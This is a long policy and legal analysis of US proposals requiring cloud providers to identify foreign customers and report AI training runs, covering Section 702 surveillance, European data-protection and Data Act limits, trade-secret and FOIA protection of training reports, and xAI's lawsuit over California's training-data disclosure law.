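If Congress does nothing before the certification expires, the agencies will generally have to return to individual court orders. Data-center landlords might still have to assist, because Title VIII allows a surveillance-court order to require help from "a landlord, custodian, or other person". But a judge would first have to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, which would make an ordinary start-up in Lisbon much harder to monitor.

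### The renewal fight

In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under it, according to Michigan Public (2026). That is a strong argument for the program, but the figure doesn't show how much of the information, if any, came from data centers.

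Supporters wanted to add the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described this as an attempt to avoid the reforms that the incoming Democratic majority would probably demand. More than 25 civil-society groups wrote to oppose it. As of November 18, negotiators hadn't decided whether to include the renewal.

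The public debate has mostly been about whether to require a warrant for searching Americans' messages, which would not protect the Lisbon start-up. The provider definition has received less attention, but it also depends on which bill passes. H.R. 8035, as introduced, would have extended Section 702 without amending it, and reviving the old law unchanged would presumably bring back the 2024 wording. Another bill in Congress would extend the program for four years but repeal the expanded definition. Members who vote for a simple renewal may therefore restore the data-center provision without debating it.

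### Selectors and customer files

Section 702 compels access to communications, but it doesn't require a provider to check customers' identities or compile a customer register. A directive is also a poor tool for finding unknown AI developers. The agencies must supply a selector for someone they have already chosen as a target, so they can't ask for everyone who rented more than 2,000 chips. A data-center landlord may not know who rented the chips anyway, since it deals only with the cloud company that owns the servers.

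The 2024 expansion is therefore weak evidence for the claim that identity checks lead to mass surveillance. It doesn't help supporters of the checks either, because it didn't give officials the customer information that BIS wanted.

The two systems could still reinforce each other. According to anoni.net, Apple's transparency report lists subscriber information and connection records among the data a FISA order can require. Under BIS's draft, the provider would hold the start-up's verified email address, the places from which the start-up used the service and a log of its connections. Those details would help an agency confirm that the start-up was foreign and abroad, and the email address could serve as a selector. The draft's exception for lawful access would permit this. If American companies kept more records on foreign customers, American intelligence could obtain more about them, a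 central concern in Europe's dispute over data transfers.

The history of the definition also supports part of CDT's worry about precedent. After the courts ruled that the definition didn't cover one company, Congress broadened it to cover a great many, then failed to pass the limit that its own members had promised. BIS's loose description of the AI models that providers would have to report carries a similar risk if officials only promise to interpret it narrowly. But BIS has less excuse for vagueness, because it can publish a threshold in operations or chips without revealing surveillance methods.

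## European data-protection law and US demands for customer records

If BIS revived its 2024 draft in full and an AI researcher in Heidelberg rented chips in her own name from an American cloud company, the company would have to collect her identity details and keep them for two years after she closed her account. It would also have to report her to the Commerce Department if her training run met BIS's conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, would apply to all three steps. It covers information about any identifiable living person and binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Breaking its main principles or its rules on sending data abroad can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

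For a provider with revenue of $100 billion, a European fine of 4% of revenue would be $4 billion, while the maximum US civil penalty for not reporting the Lisbon start-up would be about $11.5 million. Willful violations of the US rule could also send the provider's managers to prison, so it couldn't just pay the smaller sum.

Some commenters raised the GDPR in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it had tried to respect such obligations, either because the information "is not protected" or because collecting it "falls into relevant exemptions". The first reason is wrong for the researcher, whose name, phone number and login addresses are all personal data. BIS did not say which exemptions it meant.

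### Collecting her details

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a rule known as data minimization. It also needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. The obvious one here is "legal obligation", but the obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so a US regulation does not qualify.

Other legal bases cover most of what BIS wanted providers to collect. The provider needs the researcher's name, email address and payment details to perform its contract with her. It can justify some further checks by its "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud, as long as her rights don't outweigh that interest. Providers have commercial reasons to know their customers, since other networks may block a provider's addresses if one of its servers sends phishing emails.

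A provider that had never asked customers for passports until BIS required checks would struggle to argue that its business needed them. German law also lets a company copy a passport or identity card only with the holder's consent, and forbids the company from passing the copy on. The draft would let providers keep a description of the document instead of a copy, which would avoid much of this problem.

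### Keeping them for two years

Article 5 also forbids companies to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires. BIS's two-year retention period isn't necessarily too long. German tax law makes businesses keep invoices for eight years, so a provider might well keep the researcher's name and address for longer than BIS requires anyway. Records that a provider would keep only because investigators might want them one day, such as old login addresses, are harder to justify.

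The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, states in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that a private company cannot claim a legitimate interest in storing data preventively for law enforcement if the storage is unrelated to its own business. The rule comes from a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice against Meta. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, reads the judgment as allowing such storage only under a legal obligation, which again would have to be a European one.

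A provider could reply that it uses login records for its own security, which would probably justify keeping them for some months. But BIS's two-year retention period would begin when the researcher closed her account or last used it, just as the provider's own need for the records was starting to decline.

### Reporting her to Commerce

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's judgment or agency's decision ordering a company to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board interprets "decision" broadly, to include any official request from a foreign authority, whatever it is called. A standing duty to report would arguably count as a decision, and no agreement between the EU and the United States provides for reports on AI training.

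However, the guidelines apply Article 48 only when the foreign authority addresses a company in the EU. The article does not apply if the authority asks a parent company in its own country, and the parent gets the data from a European subsidiary. The BIS draft was aimed at parent companies and expressly excluded foreign subsidiaries from its definition of an American provider, as commenters had requested.

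The largest American cloud companies generally serve European customers through subsidiaries in Ireland or Luxembourg. BIS might have treated such a subsidiary as a foreign reseller of its parent's service, which would have brought the researcher back under the rule. But Order 14110 has been revoked, so a new rule might leave out the reseller checks. It would then cover her only if she rented directly from the American company.

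Even where Article 48 doesn't apply, the subsidiary would have to pass what the EDPB calls a two-step test before sending her file to its parent. It would need a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and then a ground for the transfer under Chapter V, which covers sending data abroad. If she rented directly from the American company, that company would have to pass much the same test to report her.

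Legitimate interest might be the lawful basis, though the EDPB accepts it for disclosures to foreign authorities only in "exceptional circumstances". The company has to consider how serious the suspected offense is, how much data the authority wants and what safeguards the foreign country offers. In an earlier case, the EDPB concluded that a company's wish to avoid foreign penalties did not outweigh people's rights. The provider would have a reasonable argument for answering a subpoena if American police were investigating a phishing campaign run from the researcher's account. Its argument for reporting a lawful training run that nobody was investigating would be weak.

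The researcher's consent wouldn't help much either. The European Data Protection Board considers consent usually unsuitable when an authority is exercising its powers, and she could refuse only by giving up access to the chips.

Article 49 contains exceptions for transfers that have no other legal ground. One covers important reasons of public interest recognized by European law, and fighting cybercrime would qualify. But the EDPB reads the exceptions narrowly and says they mainly concern occasional transfers, whereas BIS wanted a report within 15 days of every qualifying transaction. Another exception, for legal claims, could help a provider that had to produce the researcher's file in a lawsuit, but not one filing routine reports.

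### Why Schrems II struck down Privacy Shield

The most promising ground for the transfer is an adequacy decision, by which the European Commission declares that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without further safeguards. The current decision for the United States covers only American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

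The Court of Justice had already struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. Both cases began with a complaint by Schrems about Facebook. In the second judgment, Schrems II, the court found that American surveillance, including under Section 702, was not limited to what was strictly necessary. It also found that Europeans had no effective way to challenge that surveillance before an independent body. Privacy Shield had offered them an ombudsperson at the State Department, who could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

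The court still allowed companies to transfer data under standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the Commission, if they first checked that the other country's law would let the recipient honor them. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers it had made under such clauses and ordered it to stop the transfers. Fortune (2025) describes the approval of the new framework that July as a last-minute reprieve for Meta and many smaller companies.

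Joe Biden had prepared the way with an executive order in October 2022. *Supreme Court Undermines Section 702* (Uren, 2026) explains that the order limits intelligence collection to what is necessary and proportionate and bars agencies from taking foreign trade secrets to give American companies an advantage. It also set up a Data Protection Review Court, whose rulings bind the intelligence agencies, though complainants are unlikely to learn much because of secrecy. Europeans made only one complaint under the order in 2024. There may be few people who are worried, but a procedure that ends in an uninformative letter is also unlikely to attract many complaints.

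Under the framework, the researcher's provider could probably send her file from Ireland to Virginia. The framework's principles let a certified company depart from them to the extent American regulations require. But an adequacy decision settles only the second step of the test, so the provider would still need a lawful basis. The Commission also adopted the decision six months before BIS published its draft, so it had no reason to assess a duty to report AI customers. The researcher could not challenge that report in the new review court either, because the court handles complaints about intelligence collection.

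### Latombe and the appeal

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. It found that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges protected their independence well enough. It also held that agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval, provided a court can review the collection afterwards. King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025) notes that the ruling concerned the protection in place when the Commission adopted the decision.

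That date matters because in July 2023 Biden was still president, the privacy oversight board had members from both parties, and Congress had not yet extended Section 702 to data centers. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the Court of Justice has previously judged adequacy decisions by circumstances at the time of the legal challenge. If it does so again, Latombe's case will be much stronger.

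Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds. The first concerns the independence of the review court's judges. In the second, he argues that a body created by the American executive isn't a tribunal "established by law". In the third, he objects to bulk collection without prior authorization, and in the fourth, to the president's power to secretly update the permitted purposes of bulk collection. The appeal was still pending on November 19, 2026, according to Duball.

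The second ground seems the most awkward for the Commission. The General Court considered whether the rules protected the judges, not what kind of legal instrument contained them. But a president can revoke protections that a predecessor granted by executive order, so the Heidelberg researcher could lose access to a judge without any vote in Congress.

### A board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an American agency that checks whether intelligence programs respect privacy. Under the framework, it reviews how the complaints procedure works, and the government consults it when choosing the review court's judges, as EPIC explains. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member and the board without a quorum. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were unlawful,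 according to the law firm Hunton, but Williams was still the only member in April 2026.

The agency is still working. Its staff published a report that month praising Section 702, and in July Williams met the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, to discuss the agency's role in the framework, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. Critics doubt the independence of this work. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque of CDT, who called the Section 702 study a "BethCLOB report". European judges may well question how far they can rely on a watchdog whose only member belongs to the president's party.

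On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make when they join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the European Commission's adequacy decision for the framework expressly cites FTC members' protection from dismissal. The chair of the European Data Protection Board, in the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), asked the Commission to examine whether the ruling affects the decision.

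At a privacy conference in November, American and Commission officials said that the framework remains sound, as Duball reported. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data, and that other ways of transferring data are unaffected. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that these other transfers are affected, because companies that use contractual clauses usually rely on the oversight board or the review court when they assess American law. Schrems was preparing a new lawsuit but had not filed it.

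Propp and Swire, two American specialists in data-transfer law, and a co-author argue that the complaints procedure survives *Slaughter*. There is good reason to agree, because the ruling struck down a limit that Congress had imposed on the president, whereas the review court's judges get their protection from the executive itself. But Latombe objects to that same dependence on the executive, so the argument may strengthen his lawsuit against the framework even if it defeats a challenge based on *Slaughter*.

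The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 has not yet removed the main European complaint, because collection under existing orders can continue until March 2027. Even if Congress never revives the law, agencies will continue to gather data abroad under the president's own authority, including the bulk collection that Latombe challenges. If Congress revives it with the 2024 wording, the Commission will have to defend a broader law than the one it assessed in 2023.

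### Companies and their training plans

The GDPR protects people rather than companies. The Lisbon start-up's name, business address and order for 2,000 chips are not personal data, so its provider could report them without breaking the GDPR. The founder's passport details, the owners' names and the engineers' login addresses are personal data even though they are in a company's file. A sole trader gets the same protection as the researcher.

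A report that left out the founder, the owners and the engineers would therefore avoid most of the GDPR's restrictions. It would still fall under Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. This article requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where access would conflict with European or national law. Such data could include a training schedule or the number of chips a company has ordered, which European law protects if they qualify as trade secrets.

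As under the GDPR's Article 48, a foreign decision is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, a provider may comply only under three conditions. The foreign legal system must require the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by including a link to particular suspects or offenses. A court there must be able to review the provider's objections, and it must have the power to consider interests that European law protects. The provider must then hand over as little as it can, and it must tell the customer first unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

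A warrant naming the start-up could meet the Data Act's conditions, but BIS's training-run report almost certainly could not, because it would be triggered by the model's size and type rather than by any suspicion. Companies can therefore use the Data Act to make a version of the civil-liberties argument that individuals can make under the GDPR.

Article 32 has a gap because it covers only data held in the EU. The start-up's chips might be in Frankfurt while the American company prepares the bills in Seattle. If the chip count was always held in Seattle, Article 32 would probably not stop the company from sending it to Commerce.

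### The French Senate and the fear of lost business

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened.

Opponents of American cloud companies have quoted the first half of his answer ever since. Lawyers learned nothing new from it, because the CLOUD Act already required American providers to produce data they control abroad. The second half deserves some weight too, although it is a company's account of its own record. Any American provider would have to give the Heidelberg researcher a similar answer, and under BIS's draft it could not have told her that such disclosures were rare.

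The US Chamber of Commerce warned that the draft would cost American providers business in Europe. Such warnings have a mixed record. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programs in 2013, ITIF estimated that the US cloud industry could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. But European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and was still 15% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70%. In those years the CLOUD Act became law and the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield.

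American providers might have grown even faster without these disputes, and European politics has changed since. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software. In 2024 Amazon announced a €7.8 billion investment in a separate European cloud based in Germany, so it evidently takes customers' worries seriously. But email is easier to move than a training run that needs thousands of advanced chips. The Chamber's prediction is more believable for European governments, which can make sovereignty a condition of a contract, than for AI start-ups that go wherever they can find chips.

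### Europe's own identity checks

A supporter of BIS's draft could fairly reply that the EU demands identity checks too, and sometimes keeps the results for longer.

| Rule | Who identifies whom | How long they keep the records | Who can receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's draft | Cloud providers, their foreign customers | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Investigators on demand; Commerce for large training runs |
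| EU anti-money-laundering law | Banks, their customers and the customers' owners | Generally five years after the relationship ends | National financial intelligence units, mainly when a bank suspects a crime |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Domain-name registries and sellers, people who register names | No fixed period | Anyone with a lawful and justified request |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online marketplaces, their traders | Six months after the contract ends | Authorities on lawful demand; shoppers see some details |

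The domain-name rule is the closest match, because it is also meant to help investigators find out who is behind an internet address. It requires registries to verify a name, an email address and a phone number, and to answer justified requests for them within 72 hours. Europeans who accept this rule can hardly object in principle to a cloud company asking for the same details.

European courts have also tolerated identity registers. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU countries may require communications companies to keep all their users' basic identity data to fight crime. The European Court of Human Rights accepted Germany's registration of SIM cards the same year. The courts have been stricter about records of what people do. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic data for six months to two years. BIS's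 log of the researcher's connections looks more like traffic data than identity data.

The reply is weakest on routine reporting. A European bank generally tells the authorities about a customer when it suspects a crime, whereas BIS wanted reports on every foreigner who trained a certain kind of model. The researcher can also vote for the lawmakers who require her bank to identify her, and she can challenge the bank before a German regulator or court. She has no vote on a Commerce Department rule and, as a foreigner abroad, probably no constitutional claim against it.

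Germany or the EU could solve part of the problem by itself requiring providers to screen their customers. That legal obligation would satisfy Article 6 of the GDPR, so providers could lawfully collect the researcher's details and keep them for a fixed time. American investigators could request her file through the existing treaty on criminal cases. Reporting every training run to Washington would still require a new agreement, and European negotiators would probably ask for reports on American developers in return.

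## Training-run reports and trade secrets

If European negotiators wanted reports on American developers, they could borrow from BIS's September 2024 proposal that American companies report their own largest training runs and chip clusters. The January draft instead relied on cloud providers to report foreign customers. Both drafts would have given the Commerce Department information that developers try to keep from rivals, such as the size and start date of a training run.

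Neither became a final rule, and the revocation of Order 14110 ended the mandate for both. But BIS had already collected some of the information. According to its September notice in the Federal Register (2024), it sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning advanced models.

### What BIS wanted to know

Both drafts asked about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model.

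| | January 2024 draft | September 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Cloud providers, on foreign customers | US persons, on themselves |
| Trigger | Training a large model that could aid cyberattacks, under conditions BIS would set later | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster with fast networking that can perform more than 10^20 operations a second |
| Timing | Within 15 days of the transaction or of learning of it | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |
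| The training run | Estimated operations, start and end dates, training practices, type of chip | Current and planned training activities |
| Security | How the developer protects its weights, and serious breaches in the past four years | Physical and digital protection of the training process and the weights |
| Other matters | Anything further that BIS requests about national-security risks | Who owns and holds the weights, results of safety tests, and other safety or security information |

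The January list does not include the number of chips. The September draft would have roughly revealed that number for the largest clusters, because Order 14110 called for companies to report each cluster's location and total computing power. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the cluster threshold corresponds to 100,000 chips. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

Under the September draft, a company would first have sent BIS a short email saying it had something to report. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The draft listed topics the questions had to address but did not limit BIS to them, so a company couldn't know in advance how much it would have to disclose.

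### What commenters said about confidentiality

In the January docket, the trade groups described their concern mostly as one about customers' trust. CCIA (2024) and ten other associations warned in a joint letter that the training-run reports would undermine trust in American providers. BSA suggested that the reports cover only the amount of compute, partly to protect confidentiality. It also objected on the providers' own behalf to the yearly certification, which would describe their services and customer bases abroad. BSA thought such broad demands would make it harder for the United States to oppose similar demands from other governments.

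The September docket dealt with confidentiality more directly, because BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked how to collect and store it. CCIA (2024) wanted the rule to state that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, would not apply to the reports. It also wanted BIS to publish its security procedures and collect only the information it needed. SIIA (2024) asked for similar limits and wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated system.

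Both groups objected to sending the information by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment offers little protection if the company emails the password separately and a hacker can read the inbox. The groups' other main request was to report once or twice a year instead of quarterly. They wanted to reduce the cost of reporting, but the change would also have given BIS less current information about developers' plans.

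The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, wanted BIS to collect more information. It welcomed the September draft and proposed adding a registry of chips. It also favored security features on the chips that would verify their location and use, so BIS could check what companies reported.

### Estimating a model's size from one number

Suppose the Lisbon start-up returns for a larger run and rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the run uses 40% of their capacity, it takes

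10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

An American company would not have had to report this run in September, because the same chips would need about 289 days to reach 10^26 operations. BIS never set the January draft's technical conditions, so nobody can say whether the start-up's provider would have had to report the run.

A rival who learned the total could try to estimate the size of the model. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token, a word or piece of a word. Processing the token takes two of the six, and working out how to adjust the weights takes the other four. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute got the best results with about 20 tokens per parameter. This is often called the Chinchilla rule, after the model they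 trained to test it. It gives

operations = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters².

Dividing 3.1 × 10^25 by 120 and taking the square root gives about 500 billion parameters, which implies 10 trillion training tokens.

For many current models this estimate would be badly wrong. The Chinchilla rule gives the best model size for a given training budget but does not include the cost of running the model afterwards. Because a smaller model is cheaper to run, developers often train one on far more text than the rule implies. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter.

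Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its 14.8 trillion training tokens imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Chinchilla rule would suggest 165 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens for that total, both less than a quarter of the actual figures.

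The start-up's total is equally consistent with very different models:

| Assumption | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 500 billion | 500 billion | 10 trillion |
| 200 tokens per parameter | 160 billion | 160 billion | 32 trillion |
| 200 tokens per parameter used, with one-sixteenth of parameters used at a time | 160 billion | 2.6 trillion | 32 trillion |

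Reinforcement learning makes the estimate even less reliable. The model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, and generating those attempts can take a lot of compute without adding new text to the training data.

### What the dates and chips reveal

A rival could learn something useful from the start-up's report without knowing the model's size. The end date suggests when the start-up might release its model, so the rival could bring forward its own launch or cut prices that week. The type of chip shows whether the start-up has obtained the newest hardware.

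A rival could estimate the number of chips even if the report left it out. If the rival knew the number of operations, the dates of the run and the type of chip, it could divide the operations by the run's length and the chip's maximum speed. Assuming that the run used between 30% and 50% of the chips' capacity, the rival would get a figure between 8,000 and 13,300. The real number, 10,000, comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $43.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the start-up had recently announced that it had raised $50 million, the rival would know that the start-up couldn't afford a second attempt.

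The information in a training-run report is most valuable before the model is released. A leak three months before launch could do real damage, but the same leak a year later might do little, because the amount of compute used may already be public. Meta has published this figure for some of its models, and outside researchers estimate it for many others. In September, BIS cited one such public tracker to show that its threshold was higher than the compute used to train virtually all models then in use.

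Lawyers could disagree about whether a training run's start date is a trade secret. An influential 1939 summary of American law defined trade secrets to exclude information about "single or ephemeral events" in a business, such as the amount of a secret bid. Most modern statutes dropped that limit, so an unannounced training schedule could now qualify if the start-up takes reasonable steps to protect it. The start-up doesn't lose that protection by sharing the schedule with a cloud provider under a confidentiality agreement.

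### A provider that also builds models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to AI developers and also develop their own models. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff who had studied large cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic noted that the partnerships can give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about AI developers. The start-up's provider would know about its order even without a reporting rule, but under the January draft the provider would have learned much more. To complete the report, it would have needed to ask about the start-up's training practices and any thefts of its weights. A competitor would therefore have received this information before the government did.

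One of the draft's examples described a US company that invests in a foreign developer, partly by giving it computing credits. The company would have to report the transaction if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a covered model. An investor also has commercial reasons to want to know what a developer plans to train, which makes it harder to tell whether it is seeking the information to comply with the rule or for its own benefit.

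The start-up's main protection is its contract, which may already bar the provider from accessing its data. The start-up could also insist that only compliance staff see its answers and that nobody use them for another purpose. If the provider broke these terms, the start-up could sue for breach of contract or under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners bring trade-secret cases in federal court.

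These remedies work against a provider that copies a training method. They are much weaker against an executive who sees when the start-up's training run will end and quietly brings forward a product launch, because the start-up would probably never find out, let alone prove it. A small customer may also be unable to negotiate special terms. BSA's proposal that customers report directly to the government addresses the problem better than a contract can, because the provider would never see the answers.

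### Requests for public records

A competitor or journalist could ask BIS for the reports under FOIA, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government.

For decades, courts generally let the government withhold information it had compelled companies to submit only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money each store took in from food stamps. The Court ruled 6–3 that the department could withhold the figures because stores customarily kept them private and had supplied them under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information supplied without such an assurance can be withheld.

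An unannounced training schedule should easily meet the *Argus Leader* test, at least if BIS promises to keep it private. BIS cannot grant the explicit exemption CCIA requested, because only Congress can create an exemption to FOIA. But a written promise in the rule would supply the assurance the Supreme Court mentioned.

Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act usually does, because it makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of the employee's job. Courts have read the act to cover at least as much as exemption 4, so BIS generally could not choose to release a report that the exemption protects. A company cannot sue under the act, but since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to set aside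 an unlawful decision to release its information.

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would also have protected the September reports. The act lets the government survey companies that matter to national defense. BIS promised to treat every answer as confidential, which means officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule can be fined or imprisoned. The exception is broad because it depends on the president's judgment and doesn't require a judge's approval.

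The January draft relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has no comparable clause. The reports would probably have come under an existing Commerce Department regulation, in which the department promises not to publish nonpublic submissions unless the law requires it. The regulation also lets the department share them with allied governments when national security requires it. BSA wanted a different form of sharing, in which developers would report their compute to their home governments, which would then exchange the information. The start-up might prefer to report to the Portuguese government, but the U.S. government would still receive a copy through the exchange.

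A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify the company that submitted confidential information before releasing it. Under the January draft, the cloud provider would submit the information, so a foreign start-up might learn of a request for its training schedule only if the provider told it.

### Intruders in government systems

Confidentiality laws deter officials from leaking information but don't stop foreign spies from stealing it. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other American officials. A government-appointed review board blamed the breach on a series of security failures at Microsoft, which hosted the accounts. In 2024 BIS proposed that companies email their quarterly notices to the Commerce Department.

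The hackers would have learned from stolen notices which companies planned large training runs in the next six months, and the detailed answers would have been even more useful to them. A description of how a developer protects its weights, and of its past breaches, would help a thief decide where to look. BIS wanted these details to judge whether models were secure enough for military use, but it didn't necessarily need to keep the answers from up to 15 companies in one place. Inspectors could read the most sensitive documents at the company and record only their conclusions.

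SIIA suggested a submission portal modeled on one that the federal cybersecurity agency uses for software companies. A portal would be safer than email, but BIS would still hold information worth stealing. A hacker would find the amount of compute and the dates much less useful than security procedures, which is another reason to favor BSA's compute-only report.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

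The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and objected when the agency proposed to disclose the data and use them to assess other companies' products.

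The outcome depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for material that a company marked as a trade secret, so disclosing that material could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could use and disclose the data but chose to apply for registration anyway, so it had no claim for those submissions. It also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, because the law then contained no express promise of confidentiality, and the Court did not think the Trade Secrets Act amounted to one.

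Confidential reporting to BIS would probably not be a taking under *Monsanto*, because the information would stay secret. Publishing a report that BIS had collected under the Defense Production Act's promise of confidentiality would be much more vulnerable to a takings claim. The government could reply that companies knew about the Act's national-defense exception from the start, but this would be unconvincing if it published training schedules merely to satisfy public curiosity.

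*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) suggests a limit on how far a government can rely on *Monsanto* to avoid paying compensation by announcing in advance that it will publish whatever it collects. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand by weight and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. The companies said this would reveal their recipes. The state argued that they had accepted the condition by choosing to sell cigarettes there. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that the law would take their trade secrets without compensation.

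The Supreme Court later supported part of that reasoning in a 2015 case about raisins. It said that selling produce across state lines is not a special government benefit for which a seller must give up its right to compensation. The same seems true of renting chips to train a lawful model, because that is an ordinary commercial transaction. A government has a stronger claim to set conditions when it requires a license for dangerous pesticides.

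The Lisbon start-up may be in a better position here than under the Fourth Amendment. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that a Russian company could claim compensation for property that the US government had seized in the United States. The start-up would still have to show that its secret, or the contract through which the government obtained it, had a sufficient connection to the United States. Even then, under *Monsanto*, it could usually only seek money from the federal government after the disclosure. A court would struggle to value the loss of a three-month lead over a competitor.

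### xAI's challenge to California

The main current test of these ideas is California's AB 2013, which concerns training data rather than compute. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, whether the datasets contain personal information, how the developer cleaned the data, and when the developer first used the datasets. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defense systems but has no exception for trade secrets.

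Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, violates its freedom of speech and is too vague. In its request for a preliminary injunction, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI said the statute "hands competitors a roadmap" to the company's development methods.

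On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract. xAI acknowledged that many developers use overlapping datasets, and it didn't allege that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

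Some vagueness is understandable, because a company can hardly describe a secret in a public lawsuit without destroying it. But xAI could have identified a particular dataset or method under seal. The decision does not rule out a similar claim by a developer with better evidence.

xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection, because they help customers compare products. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which was not enough for an injunction.

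xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28 and that Bernal had paused the case in the meantime. In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answered that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. Developers must continue to publish the summaries while the court decides.

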